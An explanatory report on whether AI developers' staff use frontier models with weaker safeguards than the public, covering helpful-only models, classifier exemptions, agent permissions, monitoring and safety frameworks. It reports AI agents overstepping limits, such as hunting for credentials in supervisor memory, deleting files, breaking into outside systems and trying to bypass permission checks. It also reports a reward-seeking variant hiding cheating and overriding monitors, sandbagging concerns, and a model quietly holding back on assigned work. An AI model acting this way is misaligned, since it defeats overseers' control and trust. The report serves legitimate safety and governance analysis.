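# Weaker safeguards on frontier models used inside AI developers

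## What does it mean to say that staff get weaker safeguards than the public?

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also use them for their own work. Their engineers write code with the models and their researchers run experiments with them, often weeks or months before any customer can. Making a model available for work only inside the company that built it is called internal deployment. OpenAI staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Anthropic also deploys its Claude models internally first, as its *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes for Claude Opus 4.6.

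Some models are never released to the public. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" in August 2026 that is somewhat more capable than its Claude Mythos 5 and that it intends to keep for internal use.

Release safeguards are the protections a developer puts around a model before the public or customers can use it. Critics say that employees work without some of them, using models that refuse less, have fewer filters and have more access to company systems. Whether this is true depends on the safeguard, because developers apply safeguards in different places and remove them in different ways.

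### The layers between a user and the model

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by changing its weights, the numbers that training produces. The model therefore tends to refuse such requests wherever it is used. A developer that wants a model without this tendency has to keep an earlier version or train a different one.

A helpful-only model, which Anthropic calls a reduced-refusal model, is trained to comply with nearly every request. Anthropic makes one for each production model it tests. When Anthropic examined the Opus 4.6 variant, it found almost no overt refusals, apart from rare cases involving suicide methods or the handling of model weights. The variant seldom refused even when its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) told it to.

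Refusal training alone is not a reliable safeguard. People publish jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer questions it would normally refuse. Anthropic writes that many well-known jailbreaks work on most current models across a whole field of dangerous questions. Developers therefore add classifiers, separate models that read inputs and outputs and block or flag dangerous content. Because a classifier is separate, the developer can switch it off for one customer or one internal tool without changing the main model. An exemption is permission for a named user or organisation to work without some classifiers.

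The public's protections also vary by model. Since May 2025, Anthropic has used classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons on models under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stronger tier of safeguards. It does not require these classifiers for less capable models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, because it judges that those models could give a weapon-maker little help. The main barrier in those models is their training to refuse harmful requests.

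Usage rules are the least technical layer of safeguards. Outside customers accept terms of service before they get access, and the company can close the account of anyone it catches breaking them.

The next layer, permissions, matters mostly for agents, which are models that act through tools, for example by running commands or editing code. An agent's permissions are what it may read, change or run. A public product may limit running code, internet access or memory that lasts between sessions. Stix and colleagues sort the permissions a model might hold inside a company into reading resources, creating new ones and executing. A model that writes training code for its successor is creating a resource, and an agent that commits its own code to the company's repository without waiting for a person is executing.

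The last safeguard is monitoring, the automatic or human review of what users and models do, either live or afterwards. The essay *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* divides monitoring into logging, analysis and enforcement, so a company that stores its logs but never reads them has done only the first of the three.

Refusal training, classifiers and usage rules are mostly misuse safeguards, meant to stop people from using the model to do harm. Tight permissions and agent monitoring are largely model-behaviour safeguards, meant to stop harmful actions that the model takes without being asked. A company can apply strict safeguards of one kind and weak safeguards of the other to the same employee, and much of the disagreement about internal deployment comes from people discussing different kinds of safeguard.

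### One dangerous question, asked twice

Suppose a member of the public asks Claude Opus 4.6 how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily between people. This example uses an Anthropic model because the company's risk report describes its layers of safeguards in some detail.

The person has already accepted a usage policy that forbids work on biological weapons. The policy can't prevent them from asking a question, but it gives the company grounds to act. Classifiers check the question before the model answers. If they miss it, the model will normally decline because of its refusal training. If a jailbreak gets around that training, the classifiers also check the answer and can block it.

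A single answer that gets past the safeguards may be of little use. Anthropic assumes that someone without expertise would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to get close to a weapon, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work on every question in the field without making the answers worse. It pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new one they find. As of February 2026, it knew of no public jailbreak of this kind that beat these classifiers, but hackers and testers had found some privately, and Anthropic had taken longer than it hoped to fix them.

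Monitoring after the fact has limited relevance to this question. Anthropic had planned to run slower, more thorough classifiers over past conversations, partly to spot jailbreaks in use, but later gave this a low priority because the findings were not actionable enough. Limits on tools are barely relevant, since asking a question in a chat window requires no tools.

An Anthropic employee who asks the same thing of the ordinary released model gets the same refusal training as everyone else, but whether the classifiers run depends on how the company has set up that route to the model. Anthropic wrote in February that its automatic screening for misuse such as bioweapons development runs "heavily but not universally on internal traffic". Contractors are neither quite staff nor quite public. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*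 (2026) that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers.

The two routes differ completely if the employee can use a helpful-only model, which will answer, or at least try to. Anthropic builds such models to find out how much dangerous biology the underlying model knows, since its testers need a version that does not refuse their questions. The results approximate the worst case, in which someone steals the model or breaks its safeguards. Anthropic also uses helpful-only models to produce training data for the classifiers that protect the public. Once such a model exists, protection depends almost entirely on who is allowed to use it. Stix and colleagues suggest that access could go to the whole company, selected teams, or a handful of people such as the leadership, and note that outsiders cannot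 tell which of these a given developer has chosen.

Staff and the public are also subject to different rules. An employee has a contract and a manager, and the company knows exactly who is asking. That may deter someone planning a poisoning better than terms of service do, but it does not stop the model from answering.

Permissions matter once an employee hands work to an agent. A customer's agent normally cannot touch the developer's own systems, but an employee's agent might be able to edit the code that runs the filters or keeps the logs, and so use its permissions to get around those safeguards. A mistake could be enough to weaken the protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (end of August 2026) mentions controls, then being built, to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations than the company's standard ones.

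### The claim and what it rests on

Put together, the claim that staff get weaker safeguards has three parts:

- employees use helpful-only models, or released models with lighter filtering;
- employees and their agents hold wide permissions on company systems;
- fewer usage rules bind them.

Each part could be true without the others. For example, a company might give every engineer's agent free access to its code but restrict helpful-only models to one testing team.

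Concern about the internal use of AI models predates the specific claim that staff get weaker safeguards than the public. In January 2025 the evaluation organisation METR objected to treating public release as the moment when danger begins. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that, before any pre-release test took place, employees might misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons, and an agent with unintended goals might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company. METR was writing about the timing of these risks and did not say that companies remove protections for their staff.

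In April 2025, Stix and colleagues raised the possibility that any of the release safeguards "could, in theory, be absent" from models used inside companies. They call their account "speculative" because outsiders lack insight into what companies run internally, and their argument is circumstantial. Developers add safeguards while building a model, so a company can start using the model before they are in place. Safeguards also tend to reduce capability somewhat, which gives a company a reason to loosen them for its own staff. And the commercial reasons for careful safety work, reputation and a product that customers can rely on, are weaker when there are no customers.

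The firmest evidence Stix and colleagues give is that developers experiment with helpful-only models in research and do not offer them to the public. They add that if such a model powered a company's internal applications, staff would have capabilities that the public version withholds. They say there is no public evidence of what internal models can access, but suggest that a model could conceivably read, change or run its own training code or oversight systems. They also say it is unclear whether ordinary employees can rewrite system prompts, though one who could might instruct a model always to act in that employee's own interest.

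Nine months later, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a paper on whether American and European law covers internal use, mostly dropped the conditionals. It says that internally deployed systems "often operate with reduced safeguards and expanded capabilities" and are subject to fewer restrictions, and that frontier companies often use helpful-only models internally for research and development. A table in the paper compares what the public and staff get. The public gets models with refusal training, content filters and metered access through interfaces that log each request, while staff get reduced safeguards, helpful-only models, the power to rewrite system prompts, and agents that can launch training runs. The paper still qualifies some claims with "can" or "in some cases", but the table omits most of these qualifications.

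They also say a company might choose weaker safeguards for staff because it controls the environment and knows its users, who are employees rather than anonymous strangers. It can therefore accept more risk in return for better performance.

Kwon and Casper cite few sources for these statements. For the general point that high-stakes internal use happens with privileged access and reduced safeguards, they cite Stix and colleagues, who offered it as speculation. For the description of the public side, they cite a post about building guardrails by Databricks, a software company. For wide permissions, they cite an Anthropic post on how its teams use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as an example of a tool that can be configured to access private code and infrastructure. They cite no source for the more specific list, which includes training runs and write access to experimental code.

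For the statement about helpful-only models, they cite OpenAI's post *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025), which reports on an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models. The post does not mention helpful-only models. Its closest statement is that both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model so that the tests could run, which is common practice in testing for dangerous capabilities.

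Better evidence that such models exist comes from OpenAI, which gave helpful-only variants to the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, when the institute tested its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI separately invited a panel of subject experts to try one. Both groups were outside testers, so these cases do not show what OpenAI's own engineers use in their daily work. Anthropic says its staff do not generally use its reduced-refusal models in Claude Code or for ordinary advice.

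However, some developers say that their release safeguards, or stronger ones, also cover employees. According to Anthropic's February report, the company monitored its own staff's coding agents for signs of sabotage but had no comparable monitoring for outside customers.

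## Does trusting the user make the model itself safe?

Kwon and Casper point out that a company knows its own staff. That is a reasonable argument for relaxing safeguards against misuse, since vetting makes a malicious user less likely, but a poor one for relaxing safeguards on the model's own behaviour, because even with an honest user, a model can do harm that nobody asked for.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template for developers' reports on internal use, with separate parts on insider threats (employees or contractors who misuse or steal a model) and on models that misbehave on their own initiative. Each part covers means, motive and opportunity. Security vetting and records of past violations provide evidence about an employee's motive. Vetting the user adds nothing to the evidence about a model's motive,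 which comes from tests that tempt it to misbehave, research on its internal workings, and logs of its past misbehavior.

A model acting on its own and a person misusing it both need an opportunity to do harm. An agent without permission to delete training data can't delete it on its own initiative or on the orders of a resentful engineer. Permissions and monitoring therefore help against both dangers, while vetting helps mainly against misuse by people.

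Anthropic also treats trust in the user and the safety of the model as separate questions. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released in April 2026 to a small group of outside customers but not to the general public. The report deals only with harm that starts with the model, leaving out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes. For such harm to happen, the model must attempt something harmful and the attempt must succeed. Anthropic estimates the probability of an attempt from tests and observations of the model, and the probability that an attempt would succeed from its monitoring and security. Honest staff do not make an attempt less likely, and they make success less likely only if they notice what their agents are doing.

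By August, Anthropic had a formal definition of misalignment. Under the definition, as Mowshowitz quotes it, a computation inside a model is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's public statement of how Claude should behave). An honest employee's request can also trigger such a computation.

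A developer that says it monitors its coding agents has not answered a critic who points out that some staff can use helpful-only models, because these are different risks. Someone worried about an employee who wants to make a weapon needs to know who can use the helpful-only model, while someone worried about an agent that damages safety research needs to know what the agent can access and who would notice.

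Developers also publish less about insider threats than about dangers from the model itself. Delaney and colleagues describe reporting on insider threats as a gap in current practice. They still recommend that companies give most of this information to regulators in confidence, because a public account of the defences could help a malicious insider.

### A thousand agents with honest users

In a hypothetical example, a company runs 1,000 agents for its staff. Each takes 500 actions a day, and one action in a million is harmful in a way nobody asked for.

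- 1,000 agents × 500 actions = 500,000 actions a day
- 500,000 actions × 1/1,000,000 = 0.5 harmful actions a day

That is about one harmful action every two days, or roughly 180 a year. If the company tightened its vetting so that the share of malicious employees fell from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, this rate would stay the same, because the calculation doesn't depend on employees' intentions.

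Other measures do reduce the harm. If the company blocks nine out of ten harmful actions before they take effect, one gets through about every 20 days. Narrower permissions might not change the number of harmful actions but make each one less damaging, since losing a scratch file matters less than losing a training run.

At the same rate of harmful actions, testing before use can miss the problem. A test of 10,000 actions would have a 99% chance of finding no harmful ones. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the company would need to watch about three million actions, as many as its staff's agents would take in six days of ordinary work.

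In the example, each action fails independently of the others, but real failures probably cluster. A model may behave well almost everywhere and badly in one kind of situation, which Anthropic calls context-dependent misalignment. Staff also matter more than the calculation reflects, because a careful engineer writes clearer instructions and reads the output. But trust may also increase the risk, because a company that trusts its engineers may let their agents do more and check them less.

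Nobody has published a real figure to replace the one in a million. Anthropic (2026) gives a rough sense of scale in its assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake gave the models internet access. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have got online, and found three break-ins, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. This is not a rate for office work, because the tasks were hacking exercises. Each transcript can also contain many actions, and the search missed a batch of transcripts that later yielded a fourth case. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt to conceal it.

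Soon after disclosing the first three, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The change reflected what models had done, not anything Anthropic had learned about its staff.

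### What agents have done for users who meant no harm

Ordinary internal work has produced milder examples. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the company's tests of the model, describes a coding session in which a user asked for a bug fix and a signed commit (a code change that carries proof of who made it). The agent did not have the credentials to sign, and said so. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The agent then searched the file system for access tokens, read the source code that handled credentials in its restricted environment, and finally tried to extract tokens from the live memory of the program supervising it.

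The user in this story was at worst impatient. In other sessions in Anthropic's internal records, agents overwrote a colleague's code branch, deleted files nobody had asked them to delete, or changed a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the model's contribution. Its researchers took real internal sessions that had ended in a destructive action, cut each one off just before that action, and had the model continue from there. Without changing the user's request, they strengthened or weakened patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to emotions and character traits. Strengthening "peaceful" or "relaxed" patterns made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Strengthening patterns for frustration, paranoia, caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect.

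These experiments used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic believes the behaviour is much rarer and less severe in the final version. The sessions are still good evidence that harmless requests can lead to harmful actions. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Anthropic selected them for bad behaviour.

In another session, a safeguard on the model's behaviour worked without depending on any suspicion of the employee. An agent tried to write a script that would run with its permission checks switched off, and a classifier blocked it. The agent acknowledged that the block was right, then wrote a version that left a place for the user to add the same setting at launch. The classifier blocked that too, and the agent wrote a script without the setting or a place to add it.

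AI agents can also do harm covertly, at least in simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe experiments in which agents secretly changed code or mislabelled transcripts to influence how others would later use them. Because the researchers built the scenarios, the results show that models can act this way, but not how often they do in real offices.

### Where staff have less protection, and where they have more

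The table compares how the two kinds of safeguard apply to public and internal use. Its entries on internal use describe what can happen, and practices differ between companies.

| | Public use | Internal use: where protection can be weaker | Internal use: where protection can be stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse safeguards** | Refusal training; classifiers on more capable models; usage rules | Helpful-only models for some staff; classifiers that skip traffic marked as internal, as in the contractor case reported by The Next Web | Known and vetted users; employment contracts; access that the company can withdraw at once |
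| **Model-behaviour safeguards** | Training for good conduct; agents that mostly work on the customer's systems; limited monitoring by the developer | Agents that can reach the developer's code, training runs and safety research; new models in use before testing is complete | Closer monitoring of agents; automated review of code changes; classifiers that block risky actions |

A single employee can be in all four internal cells. An engineer might use a helpful-only model for one project, be personally known to the security team, run agents that can access valuable code, and have those agents monitored more closely than any customer's.

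A developer can lift misuse safeguards for trusted users without giving them a different model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has those safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Vetting those partners doesn't change the underlying model, so any tendency it has to behave badly remains.

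Early internal use is a weak point because the company knows least about a model when its staff first get it. Anthropic formally reviewed Model 2, which it intends to keep in-house, before deploying it internally, and started with a limited rollout in places with better controls. According to Mowshowitz, the review was much shorter than usual, consisted mostly of discussions among key people, and relied mostly or entirely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. He suggests that the main review should perhaps come before wide internal use, since that may be the most dangerous stage. This objection is strong where internal agents reach systems that customers' agents never touch. But a limited rollout is also a way to collect evidence that laboratory tests miss, as the arithmetic above suggests.

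### Does a model without refusals behave differently in other ways?

A company may not be able to remove a model's refusals without changing the rest of its conduct, because removing them means more training, and training in one habit can affect others. Anthropic's April update describes emergent misalignment, in which a model learns a narrow bad behaviour that may look harmless and then generalises it to different and possibly more dangerous behaviour. A model that has learned to help with harmful requests might, in principle, also become more deceptive.

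Anthropic tested for this in its February 2026 risk report, but the report is inconsistent about which model it tested. The introduction to the assessment names a version of Claude Opus 4.5 with reduced refusals, while the heading above the results names Opus 4.6. The tested model was probably a variant of Opus 4.6, because the results compare the variant with the ordinary Opus 4.6 and the experiment used the Opus 4.5 variant for a different purpose.

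The method was an automated behavioural audit, in which one model, the investigator, invents situations and plays the user. The model under test responds, and another model scores the transcripts. Anthropic used the reduced-refusal Opus 4.5 as the investigator and Opus 4.6 as the scorer. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, unofficial notes on the later version that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, the investigator can write the system prompt, make up tool results, write the opening of the tested model's reply, and rewind a conversation to try another approach. A single investigation can contain dozens of conversations.

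As expected, the variant refused almost nothing. When the investigator asked it to grade other models' simulated behaviour, it was also much more tolerant of help with harmful requests. If a company used such a model to monitor its agents, it might fail to flag behaviour that it should. Anthropic says that it does not generally use reduced-refusal models for this kind of grading.

Measures of deception, self-preservation, self-serving bias and intent to sabotage rose modestly but stayed within the very low range of recent models. Anthropic saw no clear case of the variant choosing to sabotage its tests or safeguards. Scores for character and welfare fell mildly to moderately, but remained within the range of Claude models from the previous nine months. The variant hallucinated slightly more, mostly where tools or data were missing or broken. Oddly, in open-ended conversations it was more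 likely than the ordinary model to describe itself as constrained by safety obligations.

The worrying measures may have risen partly because the variant is more obedient. It was significantly more willing to go along with system prompts in which it had already copied its own weights out of the company. A model that complies with nearly everything will also go along with a story in which it has escaped, which need not mean it wants to escape. Anthropic also attributes the rise to more hallucination, more open advocacy of the model's own interests, and misleading statements when recommending AI systems to users. The obedience is still a problem for anyone running an agent with wide permissions, because a bad instruction in a document or from another agent might have the same effect as the system prompt.

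Anthropic's main worry about these variants is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The company uses them to measure dangerous capabilities, so a variant that sandbagged would make the underlying model look safer than it is. Anthropic found "no legible evidence of sandbagging attempts", but says that sandbagging is hard to test for directly in many fields and that the wider assessment provides only weak, indirect evidence about it.

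Ordinary models can also hold back on assigned work. Mowshowitz describes an episode from the August risk report in which Anthropic asked Claude, with its refusals intact, to find new kinds of training data that would make models misaligned, as part of a controlled experiment. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but did not invent new ones, and the researchers found out three days later, when someone read the notebook by hand.

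There are several reasons not to lean too heavily on the February assessment:

- Anthropic describes the changes as "mild" or "modest" and gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge their size.
- The tests looked only at behaviour. For evidence about training and internal states, Anthropic relied on what it had already published about the ordinary models, on the grounds that the variants differ from them only by light additional training. Elsewhere in the same report it warns that small amounts of such training can significantly affect alignment.
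- The variant mentioned less often that it might be in a test. Anthropic thinks that it recognised tests about as often as before and simply said so less, since such remarks tend to accompany refusals. If so, its good behaviour is harder to interpret.
- Because Anthropic mostly keeps these models out of Claude Code, the results come from a model with few chances to do damage in real work.

An experiment on a different kind of variant shows how a behavioural test can mislead. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward, the score a model receives in training. Mowshowitz reports that the resulting model often cheated when the situation involved a score or a grader. If told that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or override the monitor. Without a grader, it still looked fairly well aligned. It also cheated significantly less on one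 set of impossible coding tasks when the instructions presented them as a test for cheating. An audit that never mentioned a grader, or that announced its purpose, would have made this model look safer than it was. Nothing suggests that the reduced-refusal variant has a hidden trigger of this kind, but a brief behavioural audit could miss one.

A second comparison comes from Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with light additional training to reduce refusals in classified government work. Anthropic put it through a somewhat simpler form of the audit. It cooperated significantly more with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, including some outside the areas where Anthropic had meant to reduce refusals. Measures of deception and sabotage changed little or not at all. In both cases, weakening refusals greatly changed what the model would agree to do but had little effect on what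 it did unasked. This is some evidence that the two kinds of safeguard are mostly separate, but it is weak because it comes from two light audits by the company that made the models.

Anthropic has published less about the conduct of its newer helpful-only models. Delaney and colleagues note that it used one based on Mythos Preview in a virology trial, and in September 2026 it used another to test whether an agent could run an influence campaign. Both exercises measured what a person could do with the model. Mowshowitz's long commentary on the August risk report covers the reward-seeking variant in detail but mentions no audit of a reduced-refusal one. The February findings cannot easily be applied to these newer models. In its April update, Anthropic gave less weight than before to the good record of earlier models, because capability had increased more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than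 between previous releases.

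## Which safeguards do developers say apply to their own staff?

Developers set out their rules on dangerous models in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. A framework sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the protections the company will add when a model reaches one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

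Many of the rules apply when a company "deploys" a model, and it is not always clear whether giving it to the company's own engineers counts. METR describes deployment mitigations as measures against "the unauthorized use of a model's dangerous capabilities". An employee working with the company's permission is an authorised user, so a company could have all of these measures and still give its staff a less protected model. Internal use is not among the nine points on which METR compares the frameworks.

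### Anthropic's earlier policy named employees

In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2024) wrote that its deployment standards were meant to ensure safe use by customers "as well as internal users (i.e., our employees)". The same words appear in the version in force from May 2025 until February 2026 (Anthropic, 2025).

Anthropic's policy covered employees as well as the public, but with different requirements. Any system open to general use had to withstand intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, the policy instead required "a combination of access controls and monitoring".

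Under the ASL-3 rules, Anthropic could also give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards if it first showed that other controls would "provide equivalent levels of assurance". Its examples were vetting, secure access, monitoring, logging and an incident plan. In non-binding plans from the same month, Anthropic (2026) described vetting as a "compensating control" for outside partners whose work required adjusted safeguards.

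The ASL-3 deployment rules dealt with misuse, and vetting staff is at least the right kind of substitute for classifiers that block misuse. It is hard to judge whether vetting works as well, because a company can measure how many dangerous questions a classifier blocks but has no similar test of how well its hiring process screens out dangerous people.

Anthropic also narrowed its protection against theft by insiders. Its October 2024 security rules listed employees among the people who might steal a model's weights. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from this protection. Its February 2026 risk report uses that term for anyone who has standing access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came from "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models", and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft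 to give them that access. It reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much.

That argument was about theft, but it could also justify giving a few employees an unfiltered model. It gets weaker as more employees get access, and it assumes that one malicious expert with an unfiltered model is a tolerable risk.

### What the current policy covers

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The version in force since July 8, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer has the sentence about employees, and no other clause names them as users covered by the deployment safeguards.

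The new policy centers on a table that lists, for each dangerous capability, Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, because a careful company that paused while others carried on might leave the world less safe.

For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers and access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers. The matching recommendation is that a developer should make a strong argument that neither its "product surfaces" nor theft of its model weights will make people much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Elsewhere in the table, Anthropic distinguishes product surfaces from internal tools, so a developer could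 meet this recommendation while its staff used an unfiltered internal tool.

Anthropic mentions malicious employees only for a much higher threshold, which it calls automated R&D. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to keep accelerating.

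Anthropic recommends that at that point a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument has to account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces". It would probably require an internal usage policy and controls that make it harder for anyone, including the chief executive, to get around that policy.

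The phrase about less restricted tools is part of Anthropic's advice to all developers on what to plan for. Anthropic does not say that its own staff have such tools, but it considers them likely enough to mention.

For the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or models. The recommendation on insiders would become a commitment only in certain circumstances. If Anthropic had a model past the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would require a strong argument along the lines of its recommendations and delay development if necessary. It also promises to match its competitors if all those at the frontier can make such arguments.

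Developers can change the threshold. In July Anthropic made clear that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Mowshowitz writes that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects a leading company to change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects companies to be careful with a model that is obviously risky but has not technically crossed a threshold.

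The policy addresses internal use more directly when the danger is the model's own behaviour. Anthropic writes that, in the near term, sabotage is most relevant to systems used extensively inside major AI companies, because those systems could affect how their successors are trained and tested. It recommends limiting what models can reach, reviewing code, and monitoring or restricting how models behave and how people use them internally. Anthropic makes a narrower commitment for itself, which is to describe its monitoring and the remaining risk in its risk reports.

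Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with what a risk report describes or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It could therefore weaken a safeguard that applies to staff without breaking the policy, as long as it disclosed the change. However, it also says it should try hard to keep lasting changes from raising the risk significantly.

### Which internal models the public hears about

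Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all its publicly deployed models. The report covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose much greater risks than earlier ones, either from misalignment or from automated research. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. If Anthropic makes this determination between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

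Anthropic's test for whether a risk report must cover an internal model does not include weapons capabilities. Suppose Anthropic built a model for its own biologists that was far better at virology than earlier models but no more autonomous. The next risk report would have to cover the model if Anthropic released it, but if only staff used it, its skill at virology would not trigger a report. Anthropic could still choose to cover it.

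The public may also learn of a model well after staff start using it. If Anthropic begins using a qualifying model internally between reports, the next report has to explain how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable.

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected violations of its policy. About once a year, an outside reviewer examines whether the company followed the main procedures, but not whether the safeguards worked. The policy is voluntary. Anthropic (2026) says on its transparency page that a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, addresses its legal obligations.

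### "Heavily but not universally"

Anthropic says in its February 2026 risk report that misuse screening runs "heavily but not universally on internal traffic." This is the company's clearest public statement about such screening for staff, and it appears in an appendix that is mostly about catching sabotage by models.

If the sentence is accurate, a strong version of the critics' claim, that staff generally work without misuse screening, is wrong, though the screening does not cover everything staff do. Anthropic does not say what percentage it covers, although the same appendix gives detailed figures for how much of its employees' coding work the sabotage monitor covers. It also does not say which tools or teams are left out, or why. It calls the systems "monitoring", which leaves open whether they block a dangerous answer or only flag it for someone to read later.

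Even a percentage would be little help in judging how serious a gap is, because that depends on where the gap is. The February report lists internal models that do narrow jobs, such as producing training data or scoring answers for use in training. If the unscreened traffic came from automated jobs like these, few people would have a chance to misuse it. If it came from a chat tool running a helpful-only model, a gap of 1% could matter more than all the other gaps.

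Anthropic has been more explicit about safeguards during testing. After models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests this summer, Anthropic said the models were "intentionally running without cyber safeguards for evaluation purposes". The tests ran in an outside company's environment. They show that Anthropic sometimes removes these safeguards for testing, but not whether it removes them from an ordinary engineer's tools.

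### Do staff get a model before its review is finished?

The timing of reviews also matters, because a safeguard designed after testing can't protect people who use the model during testing. In February, Anthropic said that a new model usually spends several days or weeks in gradual internal use before staff treat it as a default, but that this was not a strict rule.

Anthropic's staff also got Mythos Preview before any customer did. In its April update, Anthropic lists "pilot internal usage" as part of the evidence for its assessment of the model's alignment, along with a formal audit and checks of the training data, so some employees were using the model while the company was still gathering evidence about it. By the time of the update, staff across research, training and security were using it widely, sometimes with little human involvement.

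Mowshowitz thinks a pilot provides valuable evidence if the company monitors it properly. But a pilot is a weaker protection than a review that has to finish first, such as Anthropic's shortened review of Model 2.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in force in December 2025, which METR quotes, has two levels, High and Critical. A High model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, while a Critical model could create a new kind of threat.

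In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a regulated or novel threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

The two levels trigger protections at different times:

- A High model needs security controls while OpenAI develops it, and safeguards against severe harm "before they are deployed".
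- A Critical model needs safeguards against severe harm during development as well, "irrespective of deployment plans".

Suppose OpenAI trains a model that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Security controls must protect it from the start. OpenAI's researchers then use the model for four months before its release. Whether the framework requires misuse safeguards during those months depends on whether use by staff counts as deployment, which is unclear from the passages METR quotes. If the model could also help an expert design a new pathogen, the safeguards would have to be in place during development, whether or not use by staff counts as deployment.

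OpenAI's answer to a 2025 survey suggests that its rule for High models applies only to external release. Asked what it requires before broad internal use, OpenAI cited only its rule for Critical models, which it said applies "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". On that reading, the framework would let staff use a High model without the safeguards required for release. OpenAI may still apply them, since the framework sets a minimum.

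### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies' frameworks differ most in what they count as a danger. METR compared the versions in force in December 2025.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Separate sets of levels cover misuse, machine-learning research, and misalignment, the last of which addresses harm that begins with the model. METR lists Google DeepMind among the companies that set conditions for halting both deployment and development. A halt to development matters more for staff because it can apply to a model that the company never plans to release.

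Meta says "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the danger. That would presumably end most internal use too, although the rule mentions only development. Meta's thresholds cover cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and METR lists none for a model that acts against its developer's wishes. An agent that damaged Meta's own research might therefore never trigger the rule.

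xAI's Risk Management Framework covers both malicious use and loss of control. Its wording is looser, since it describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". METR counts xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, but not among the eight with conditions for halting development. If a dangerous xAI model were still in development, the framework might delay its release without stopping staff from using it.

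### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, asked developers in its July 2025 survey what level of safety testing they require for broad internal deployment. The possible answers ranged from no formal requirements to the same effort as for release. The institute also listed safeguards and asked developers which ones they require for staff.

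| | Zhipu AI | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requirements before broad internal use** | Formal, but less stringent than for release | No formal requirements | Cited its rule for Critical models |
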